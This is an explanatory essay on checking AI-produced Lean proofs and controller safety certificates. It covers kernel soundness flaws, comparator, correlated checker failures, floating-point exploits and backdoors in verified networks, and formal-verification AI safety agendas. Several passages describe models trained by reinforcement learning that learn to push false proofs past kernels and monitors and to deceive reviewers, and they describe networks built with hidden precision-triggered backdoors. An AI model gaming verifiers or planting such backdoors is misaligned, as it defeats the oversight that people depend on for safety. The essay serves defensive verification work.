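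The three August flaws all require a deliberately constructed input, so someone writing ordinary proofs in good faith would be very unlikely to run into them. None of this means that mathematicians have been relying on false theorems. The flaws matter for proofs from an untrusted source, such as a certificate from an opaque producer.

### How Lean handles a proof from a stranger

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes but isn't written to get around the system. To trust an honest proof, it is usually enough to see that Lean accepts it and to look at the axioms it uses. Unreviewed proofs written by a language model count as malicious in this classification. The Lean proof that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Cao and colleagues would count as malicious until a person had read it.

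A malicious file can do more than exploit the kernel. Lean files may contain programs that run while Lean is reading the file, and such a program could change the meaning of a theorem, insert a theorem without a proof or tamper with the user's computer. For these cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which Lean's developers originally built for mathematics competitions between AI systems. As Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the procedure works like this:

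1. The user writes the theorem in a *challenge* file and leaves out the proof. The stranger supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system where the files' programs can do little damage.
3. It exports the definitions and proofs to a format that contains no runnable code.
4. It confirms that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge, including every definition that the theorem uses.
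5. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for this, through nanoda as well.

The fourth step supports premise 3, that the checker reads the claim the user means. Comparator would reject a stranger's file that redefined "unsafe" so that the tank overflowed only at 50 metres, but it cannot detect a mistake in the user's own challenge file. The fifth step would reject the proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which needed an extra axiom to exploit a flaw outside the kernel.

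A challenge can also leave a definition open for the stranger to fill in. Comparator then confirms that the definition has the right name and type, but not that it is what the user wanted. Suppose the challenge asks for a statement X that is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the user hopes for a plain "true" or "false". The stranger could submit the Riemann hypothesis itself as X, and the proof would be trivial and correct. Lean's developers advise users to have another verifier, possibly a person, check every definition a stranger fills in. A controller proposed by a language model would be such a definition.

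The release notes from July to September confirm eight flaws in Lean's kernel, module system and runtime. The table shows which of them someone could have exploited to get an invalid proof past comparator.

| Kind of flaw | Repair released | Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Comparator with up-to-date nanoda added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray variables allowed in some definitions | 22 July | Safe | Safe |
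| Unchecked part of a nested type | 28 July | Exposed | Safe |
| Some propositions not recognised as such | 10 August | Exposed | Safe |
| Clash with names the kernel uses internally | 10 August | Safe | Safe |
| Error in the module system | 10 August | Safe | Safe |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Exposed | Safe |
| Badly formed expressions not rejected | 21 August | Exposed | Exposed |
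| Overflowing counter in the runtime | 21 August | Exposed | Safe |

For the first five, Lean's developers state whether comparator was affected. The last three are in the kernel or the runtime beneath it, and comparator uses both, so it would have had them too. Comparator with Lean's kernel alone would have stopped three of the eight flaws, because it keeps the stranger's programs away from the kernel. That separation doesn't help if the flaw is in how the kernel checks the exported proof. With an up-to-date nanoda, comparator would have stopped seven. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited the remaining flaw, although Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it.

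### How an imperfect checker brings the producer back

If the checker is sound, an accepted claim is true whoever produced it. Once false claims can pass, the user has to ask how likely it is that an accepted claim is true. Let p be the share of submitted claims that are true, t the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and f the share of false claims that it accepts. By Bayes' rule,

probability that an accepted claim is true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

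When f is zero, the result is 1 for every p above zero, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the producer. For any other f, the result depends on p, how often this producer's claims are true.

Suppose a producer submits 1,000 true claims and 99,000 false ones, and the checker accepts 900 of the true ones. If it also accepts one false claim in a million, it will accept about 0.1 false claims on average, so an accepted claim has about a 99.99% chance of being true. If it accepts one false claim in ten, it will accept 9,900 of them, and the chance drops to about 8%.

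Both figures can describe the same checker with the same flaw. A producer that makes honest mistakes will rarely produce the unusual certificate that triggers the flaw, but one that searches for such certificates may often succeed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, about 105,000 attempts per false claim would be enough to get one claim in ten through. A program can make that many attempts unnoticed unless the user limits or counts them.

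The situation is worse in a proof assistant, because a proof of falsehood can be used to prove any claim. A producer that has found one can attach it to all 99,000 false claims. An accepted claim then has a 0.9% chance of being true, slightly lower than before the check, until somebody repairs the flaw.

To be 99% sure of an accepted claim in this example, the user would need a checker that accepts at most about one false claim in 11,000. Alternatively, the user could look for a better producer. If 90% of the claims were true, an accepted claim would be about 99% likely to be true even with a checker that accepts one false claim in ten. A sound checker makes it unnecessary to inspect the producer or test the controller to judge the claim, but when the checker can accept false claims, both become useful again as ways to estimate p.

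All these rates are invented for the example, and the value of f for a real kernel is hard to know. A period without reported flaws is weak evidence that f is small, because the flaws that Lean's developers repaired in the summer were in the kernel before anyone reported them.

### Why the error rates of several checkers don't multiply

If two checkers each wrongly accept one false claim in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but only if their errors are independent. In the example above, that would raise the probability that an accepted claim is true from 8% to about 48%, assuming that both checkers accept the same 900 true claims.

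Multiplying the two checkers' error rates is valid only if a false claim that passes one checker is no more likely to pass the other. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this condition can fail even when nobody is trying to cause errors. It fails for two further reasons when the producer searches for claims that pass the checkers.

First, a capable producer is more dangerous to both checkers. Suppose one false claim in ten comes from a strong producer, which fools each checker 91% of the time, and the rest come from weak ones, which succeed 1% of the time. On average, each checker still accepts one false claim in ten. But the strong producer gets past both checkers about 83% of the time, even if its successes against them are independent. Adding the second checker therefore only reduces the share of false claims accepted from 10% to about 8.3%, not to 1%, and an accepted claim has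 only about a 10% chance of being true.

The other reason is that the producer can design a single certificate to trigger the flaws in both checkers. Nanoda and Lean's kernel had unrelated bugs, so a proof that triggered one by accident would almost never have triggered the other, but the Collatz proof was built to trigger both.

Checkers can also share a flaw, like the one from August that affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean's developers run a public collection of tests, the Lean Kernel Arena, that makes shared flaws easier to see. Its *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* lists the results of 18 programs on one false proof. Fourteen reject the proof, while an older version of the official kernel and a program called "parse-only" accept it. Of the other two, one stops with an error and one gives no verdict.

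The fourteen rejections are not all independent, though. Several of the programs have names derived from nanoda's, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a further one as a modified copy of nanoda. Sonanoda rejects all 49 of the false proofs in its test results, but people had already thought of those proofs, and a producer searching for one that passes will look for others.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* covers a mistake that programmers could easily make independently. When somebody submits an inductive type with its rules, the checker is supposed to work out the rules itself and compare them with the submitted ones. A checker with this mistake accidentally compares the submitted rules with themselves, so any rules pass. The effect is the same as at the first of TorchLean's three levels, where the checker takes the limits from the file without recalculating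 them.

A second checker is still worth running. Kumar's proof needed a flaw in each checker, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it while Lean's kernel was still flawed. A second checker protects best when different people wrote the two checkers in different languages and with different designs, which is an argument for nanoda over a copy of Lean's kernel. It's also important to keep every checker up to date.

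Users can also recheck a stored certificate with a repaired checker, or with one written after they first accepted the claim. If that checker rejects the certificate, they can take the controller out of service until a new certificate passes.

### How much belongs in a kernel

Several of the flaws from the summer involved inductive types. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, July 2026). He was careful not to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and another could turn up at any time. His main lesson from the case, as the title suggests, was that a kernel should do as little as possible.

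Isabelle's kernel needs no special rules for inductive types in ordinary mathematics. When a user defines one, a program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler ingredients and proves that it behaves as it should, and the kernel checks each step. If that program has a bug, the kernel usually rejects the faulty step and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the corresponding code is part of the kernel, so a bug in it can make a contradiction provable.

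Defenders of Lean's approach justify putting so much into the kernel by pointing out that many people who use Lean and Rocq want to write programs and prove things about them in the same language. These users also want the kernel to calculate with those programs directly, which is natural and fast when inductive types are built in. If the kernel had to work through a long construction for every type, some proofs would take much longer to check.

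Breitner has started a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that a simpler checker can confirm them. It has already caught two false proofs that exploited the kernel's reuse of earlier comparisons. Lean may be able to keep its fast kernel for everyday work, while people who receive proofs from strangers also run this slower check.

For controllers, Paulson's point also applies to the choice of certificate. To accept a Lean proof that a network's output stays below a limit, the user has to trust all of Lean's kernel, while accepting Farkas multipliers for the same claim only requires trusting a checker that multiplies, adds and compares numbers. A dishonest producer has far fewer places to look for a flaw in the simpler checker. But Farkas multipliers are less flexible, and a condition that contains a cosine, such as O4, may well need a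 general proof.

### A bet on undetected false proofs

In September 2026, two people who work on formal proofs made a public bet of $256 on whether, within a year, a false proof would fool the experts for a while. One has a background in cybersecurity and expects that it will happen. The other writes and reviews Lean programs for a living and bets against it.

The security specialist wins if somebody publishes an AI system's purported Lean proof of an important result, the proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a theorem that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

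The security specialist's main argument is that training could teach models to get false proofs past the kernel. AI companies want tasks whose answers a program can grade, and formal proofs are the best example because the kernel gives a clear verdict. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes, and it has repeatedly produced models that cheat. If a false proof earns the same reward as a real one, training will favour any trick that gets false proofs through. The security specialist wonders whether such training first exposed some of the flaws that OpenAI reported, though there is no evidence that it did. Reviewers may not help much, because people are bad at spotting code deliberately written to look harmless. Both bettors worry that a model that has learned to get past the kernel and the systems monitoring it might be able to deceive people in other matters too.

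The Lean programmer agrees with much of this. More flaws will come to light, and some models will try to exploit them. But an exploit has to take some definite form inside Lean, and Lean lets a reviewer examine a proof in many ways. For example, if a reviewer writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Programs that interfere with how Lean reads a file need unusual commands, which a simple text search can often find. Reviewers can also safely study the file that comparator exports, since it contains no code that could run on their computers. An exploit may escape one of these methods, but escaping all of them is much harder. The Lean programmer also hopes that a proven kernel, or a large enough variety of checkers, will prevent such proofs from passing in the first place.

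The Lean programmer worries most about the size of a proof, because a language model can write 100 million lines and a small trick could be hidden anywhere in them. The Collatz proof was not long enough to hide its trick this way, and reviewers who examined the proof found it.

Both call on software developers to treat soundness bugs as security problems and record them in public vulnerability databases. This has begun to happen. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists flaws behind the Collatz proof with a medium severity of 6.8.

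The Lean programmer's case is the stronger one for a famous conjecture, because a claimed proof will immediately attract people who know where to look for errors. It is much weaker for controllers. A plant that retrains its controller every month would receive a new certificate each time that probably nobody would read. A false certificate that experts could expose in an afternoon might then stay in use for years.

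## What an accepted certificate does and does not say about the real machine

Even a flawless checker can only check the claim it is given. The owner of a tank wants to know whether liquid will spill, but the checker reads a file that contains equations, two sets of levels and two weights. Premise 3 is that the claim in that file is the one the owner means. This premise can fail because somebody wrote the wrong claim, the plant runs a different controller from the one in the file, the equations do not match the tank, or the file leaves out a danger the owner also cares about.

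### A correct proof of the wrong claim

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line Lean example. The first line redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which follows immediately because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's build command and the standard tool for rechecking proofs in the kernel both accepted the file, and the command that lists a proof's axioms showed nothing unusual. When a user printed the theorem, Lean displayed "1 + 0 = 0".

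The kernel correctly accepted the statement, which is true, but the reader mistakenly assumes that the plus sign has its usual meaning. Someone could also redefine the plus sign in the tank's equation, 0.9h + q. If "+" meant "the smaller of the two", the next level could never exceed 1 metre, because q is at most 1. Every controller would then be provably safe, and the printed claim would still look right.

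Nobody has to plan such a trick. Rute mentions an earlier bug exposed by a DeepSeek language model's proofs, in which an ordinary proof command could cause a theorem to skip the kernel. Training that rewards accepted proofs can teach a model to use such a bug again.

Rute's remedy is to compare the submitted theorem with a reference statement that someone else has written, tested and inspected, and comparator now does this. Controller certificates need the same separation, so the checker must build the proof obligations itself from a specification that the producer cannot change. Cao and colleagues do this in LLM2Cert by deriving one obligation from each premise of the safety theorem.

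If the producer could write the list of obligations in the two-variable example, it could leave out O4 and submit a useless controller that always outputs zero. Its proofs of O1, O2 and O3 would be correct, but none would concern the machine's motion. O1 requires the inputs to stay between −1 and 1, which a constant output of zero satisfies. O2 and O3 concern only W, the starting set and the unsafe set, so they hold for W = 1 − x₁² − x₂² however the machine moves.

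An independent specification can still contain a mistake. If an engineer swaps the two limits of the tank's starting set, so that levels must be at least 3 metres and at most 0, the set is empty and every controller satisfies the claim. Testing the specification on cases with known answers can catch such errors. For example, a controller that always keeps the inlet fully open floods the tank, so a specification under which it counts as safe must be wrong.

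As programs take over the search for proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

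### A certificate for a different controller

Engineers usually train a network in one program and verify it in another, so they have to convert it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conversion can change the network's behaviour. Some converters run the network once and record the operations it performs. If the original program can take several paths, the recording contains only the one taken in that run.

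Suppose the tank's control program opens the inlet fully while a "fast fill" button is on, and otherwise follows max(0, 0.8 − 0.2h). If nobody presses the button during the recorded run, the exported file contains only the formula. The number 4 is a valid certificate for the formula, but the plant runs the whole program. If someone presses the button at 3 metres and leaves it on, the tank overflows within four minutes.

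Even when the conversion is perfect, the surrounding software can be wrong. George and colleagues list wrong number formats, wrong conventions for the edges of images and mismatched data preparation among the common errors. Data preparation would be mismatched if, for example, training used levels in metres while the plant's software reported the level as a fraction of the tank's height. At 4 metres the network then receives 0.8 and sets the inlet to 0.64 instead of shutting it. The closed loop changes from 0.7h + 0.8 to 0.86h + 0.8, and a tank that starts at 3 metres overflows in the ninth minute, even though the network still has its certified weights.

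TorchLean uses a single description of the network for running it, training it and checking its certificates. This removes several conversions, but George and colleagues acknowledge that the fast routines that run on graphics processors remain outside the proofs. The plant also needs a way to confirm that it has loaded the certified file, such as comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights.

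Run-time checking avoids most of these problems because the monitor reads the inlet setting just before it reaches the valve, whichever file or path of the program produced it. The monitor still needs the level in the right units.

### Rounding

Most verification methods treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

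Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute a verifier's claims. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in small colour pictures. For many images, the verifier MIPVerify claimed that no change within a small limit per pixel could alter the network's answer. They attacked these claims in three steps:

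1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just still made the claim.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer.
3. They made tiny random adjustments, of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding errors pushed the network to a different answer.

They tried 32 images for each network with each of five ways of running it, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. One of the five is a faster method with larger rounding errors, which accounted for 32 of the successes from only 64 cases.

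These images were chosen because they lay at the edge of what the verifier would accept. A second verifier, CROWN, which uses looser bounds, could confirm the claim for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it would not have made the false claims. The margin from looser bounds protects well against accidental rounding errors, but much less against a producer that can design the network to magnify them. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN certified, then found counterexamples on all five ways of running it.

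Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a backdoor. They gave a digit-recognising network an extra neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. The result depends on how many digits the computer keeps or the order in which it adds, and it determines whether the network gives right or wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. On one graphics processor, another version scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

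The researchers tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All caught the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, but none caught the hardest of these or the one that depends on precision. The hardest became active in none of the eight computing environments they tried, but a claim that covers every environment would still have to rule it out.

Exact arithmetic in the checker does not solve this. The checker of Desmartin and colleagues calculates with exact fractions, so it proves a claim about the exact network, while the plant runs the rounded one. Szász and colleagues offer no finished solution, but they expect that practical verifiers will have to assume a fixed environment and follow its precision, rounding and order of addition exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps large enough that the computer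 can round away every accumulated error.

Rounding is harmless for the tank. It changes the inlet setting by less than a millionth of a metre, and the certificate leaves at least 0.4 metres to spare from any level up to 4 metres.

Sensors and valves can round more coarsely. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes a "dead zone" around the target in which a controller can no longer make small enough corrections. If the tank's gauge rounds to the nearest half metre, the network receives 2.5 metres when the level is just below 2.75 and 3 metres when it is just above. The inlet then switches between 0.3 and 0.2, and the level keeps moving between about 2.68 and 2.78 metres. This makes it false that the level settles at 2.67 metres, but the tank still never overflows, because a gauge error of a quarter of a metre changes the inlet setting by at most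 0.05.

### How wrong the equations can be

The same reasoning applies to errors in the model. The tank's certificate still holds if the level after each minute is up to 0.4 metres higher than the equations predict, which covers a completely blocked outlet. The next level is then h + 0.8 − 0.2h, which is exactly 4 metres when h is 4 and lower when h is lower. But if a valve sticks fully open when the level is 4 metres, it adds a metre that the equations leave out, and the tank overflows.

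The barrier in Cao and colleagues' example has a margin too. They do not calculate it, but it follows from their figures by simple arithmetic. Their proof shows that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle where W = 0. Suppose the real machine's two variables change at slightly different rates from those in the model, and call the two differences d₁ and d₂. By the chain rule, the real rate of W is the modelled rate plus

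−2x₁d₁ − 2x₂d₂.

The slopes −2x₁ and −2x₂ form an arrow, the gradient of W, whose length is 2 on the circle because x₁² + x₂² = 1 there. If the combined size of the error, √(d₁² + d₂²), is at most ε, the extra term can lower the rate of W by at most 2ε. The real rate is therefore at least

0.3 − 2ε,

which is positive whenever ε is less than 0.15. Any smaller error in the modelled rates of change leaves the proof intact, whatever its cause. An actuator that delivers only 80% of each input, for example, causes an error of at most about 0.13 on the circle. The true minimum rate of W is about 0.83, so a sharper proof would tolerate errors up to about 0.41.

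The error may vary over time, and its size matters only on the circle. But the calculation does not cover sudden jumps, such as when a collision moves the machine across the circle without it passing through the states in between.

The proof can tolerate an error of at most 0.15. No proof can establish that the real error is smaller, so engineers need evidence about the machine. Some can come from physical limits, such as the strongest wind the machine will face or the manufacturer's tolerance for a motor. The rest has to come from measurements. Engineers could bring the machine to points on the circle, apply the controller's inputs and compare the measured rates of change with those in the model.

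Suppose the largest measured difference is 0.05 and the instruments are accurate to 0.02. That leaves 0.08 for points that have not been measured. If the model's error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, every point on the circle must lie within 0.16 of a measured one, and twenty evenly spaced measurements are enough to ensure this.

Like the proof by five tests of the tank, this argument relies on a limit on how fast something can change. In the tank proof, the limit applied to the result and came from the weights and equations. The 0.5 limits how fast the *error* in the equations can change, so it can only come from knowledge of the physical machine. The measurements also describe the machine on the day of the test, and parts wear out. Even so, twenty measurements are far easier to obtain than the billions of hours of testing needed to support a very strict safety claim. The certificate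 makes this possible by reducing a claim about every future run to a limit on the error at a known set of states.

Engineers can keep comparing the model with the machine after deployment. Ammann's programme includes tools that check whether new observations fit the mathematical model and warn people when they do not. For the two-variable machine, such a tool could warn engineers when the measured error approaches 0.15.

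### Dangers outside the claim

A certificate can be correct and apply to the right controller and machine, yet still omit something the user needed. The tank's claim, for example, covers overflow but not the pump running dry.

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, together with Lean proofs that it is correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a language model, Claude, to attack the library in April, after removing the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes.

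After about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two flaws elsewhere.

One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, a part no theorem covered. A file begins with information about its contents, including their size, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the size against the actual file. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program.

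The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around, so if n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, which could overwrite other memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then. It is separate from the overflowing counter that Lean's developers repaired in August.

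The theorem about compressing and decompressing remained true as a statement about lean-zip's definitions. But it covers only data that the library has compressed, so it does not apply to a file an attacker has written by hand. It also does not cover memory use. It does not require compression either, since a program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it.

The result is still good evidence for proofs. The same post cites a 2011 study of the verified compiler CompCert, which found no bugs in the parts with proofs and some in a part without them. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components withstood long attacks by security experts, including on a crewed helicopter. In these cases, attackers had to look for flaws outside what the proofs covered, and a producer that wants a dangerous controller accepted would do the same.

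### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer objected to the idea of proving programs correct. He argued that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but that people can learn only from experience what a physical computer will do when it runs the program, because its behavior is a matter of cause and effect. On this view, no proof can guarantee that the tank will not overflow, because an overflow is a physical event.

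People had been proving programs correct for about 40 years by then. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates the practice to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann in the 1940s. Ten computer scientists attacked Fetzer's article in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, and accused him of misrepresenting their field and wrongly assuming that verification was meant to give an absolute guarantee. The reading list in *Philosophy of Computer Science* shows that the signatories included Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, and that Lawrence Paulson was among the others who replied.

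Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a very short refutation of the claim that nobody can ever verify a program. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but it relies on a specification with no practical use, and it does not address specifications that depend on how a machine behaves.

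Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which narrows the disagreement considerably. In applied mathematics, a theorem supports a conclusion about the world only when combined with a premise that somebody has to check by observation. For the two-variable machine, the theorem is that the machine stays safe if the error in its modelled rates is below 0.15 on the circle. Fetzer was right that no proof establishes that the error is below 0.15. But engineers know from the theorem exactly what to measure and how accurately. Without it, they would have to observe the machine until they had seen enough runs to judge whether it is safe.

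His objection applies equally to testing and to inspecting the producer, which also depend on premises about the physical world. A certificate still depends on such premises, but it can make them explicit and small.

### From controllers to general AI

Some researchers want to extend the method from controllers to AI in general. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so people could require an AI that nobody understands to attach a proof of safety to each action it recommends. A checker could confirm the proof even if nobody knew whether the AI was well-meaning.

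Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems find useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would remain responsible for the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the resulting programs not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Secure hardware would operate only with a valid proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, but machines that make DNA operate only if they receive a proof that the product is safe.

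*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general framework with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the tank example, these correspond to the equations, the sets of levels and the checker.

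Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of possible world models, rather than assuming that anyone has a perfect one, and they allow a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. For example, if engineers do not know whether the tank loses 5% or 10% of its contents each minute, they can require the certificate to hold in both cases. It holds in both, since the next level is at most 3.8 metres even with the slower drain. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the world model include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

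Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes that formal verification can work for the dangers that matter most. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he doubts anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions for a program to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point about biology. The speaker compares the knowledge such proofs would need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software but considers it no substitute for other AI safety work, and thinks a developer who used only verified software in place of generally capable AI could not compete.

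Defenders of the approach accept many of these limitations but still support it. They expect ordinary testing to become less adequate as attackers become much more capable, and proofs to become easier to produce as AI gets much better at mathematics. Others point out that engineers do not have to verify everything at once. Chip designers already prove smaller parts of a design correct and test the whole with random simulations.

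AI that is good at mathematics addresses only part of the criticism. It can find certificates faster and may help to write models, but it cannot deduce from mathematics alone how a new virus behaves in the human body. A cautious world model does not solve the problem in such cases either. The less people know, the more possibilities the model has to include, and at some point no certificate covers them all. If the tank model includes a valve that may stick fully open, the safety claim cannot be proved, because it is false under that model.

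Dickson's argument is weaker for controllers. The barrier example needs only equations whose error stays below 0.15 at certain states, not a complete theory of the machine. Engineers can often obtain a limit like that for a tank or a motor. Nobody can yet write down the state, the unsafe set or the size of the error for the claim that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about false theorems also assumes a sound checker, and the flaws found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that this assumption needs its own support.

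The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a body funded by the British government. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would provide guarantees for uses such as electricity grids and clinical trials. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the programme had cancelled its £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme put its effort into tools for modelling and proof instead.

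The updated plan of May 2026 adds a political reason. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Energy, transport and medical devices remain possible later uses. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA.

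Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change. Dalrymple mentioned faster feedback in information technology, and attacks on software have become a more urgent problem. Still, the programme has moved towards the kind of system that is easiest to model accurately, and verified software is the part of the agenda that the speaker in the FAR.AI talk welcomed.

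The web page for ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme describes a current call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state which attacks and assumptions the proofs cover. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each verified system. That team can look for flaws like those that fuzzing found in lean-zip, either in code that no theorem covers or in the underlying software.
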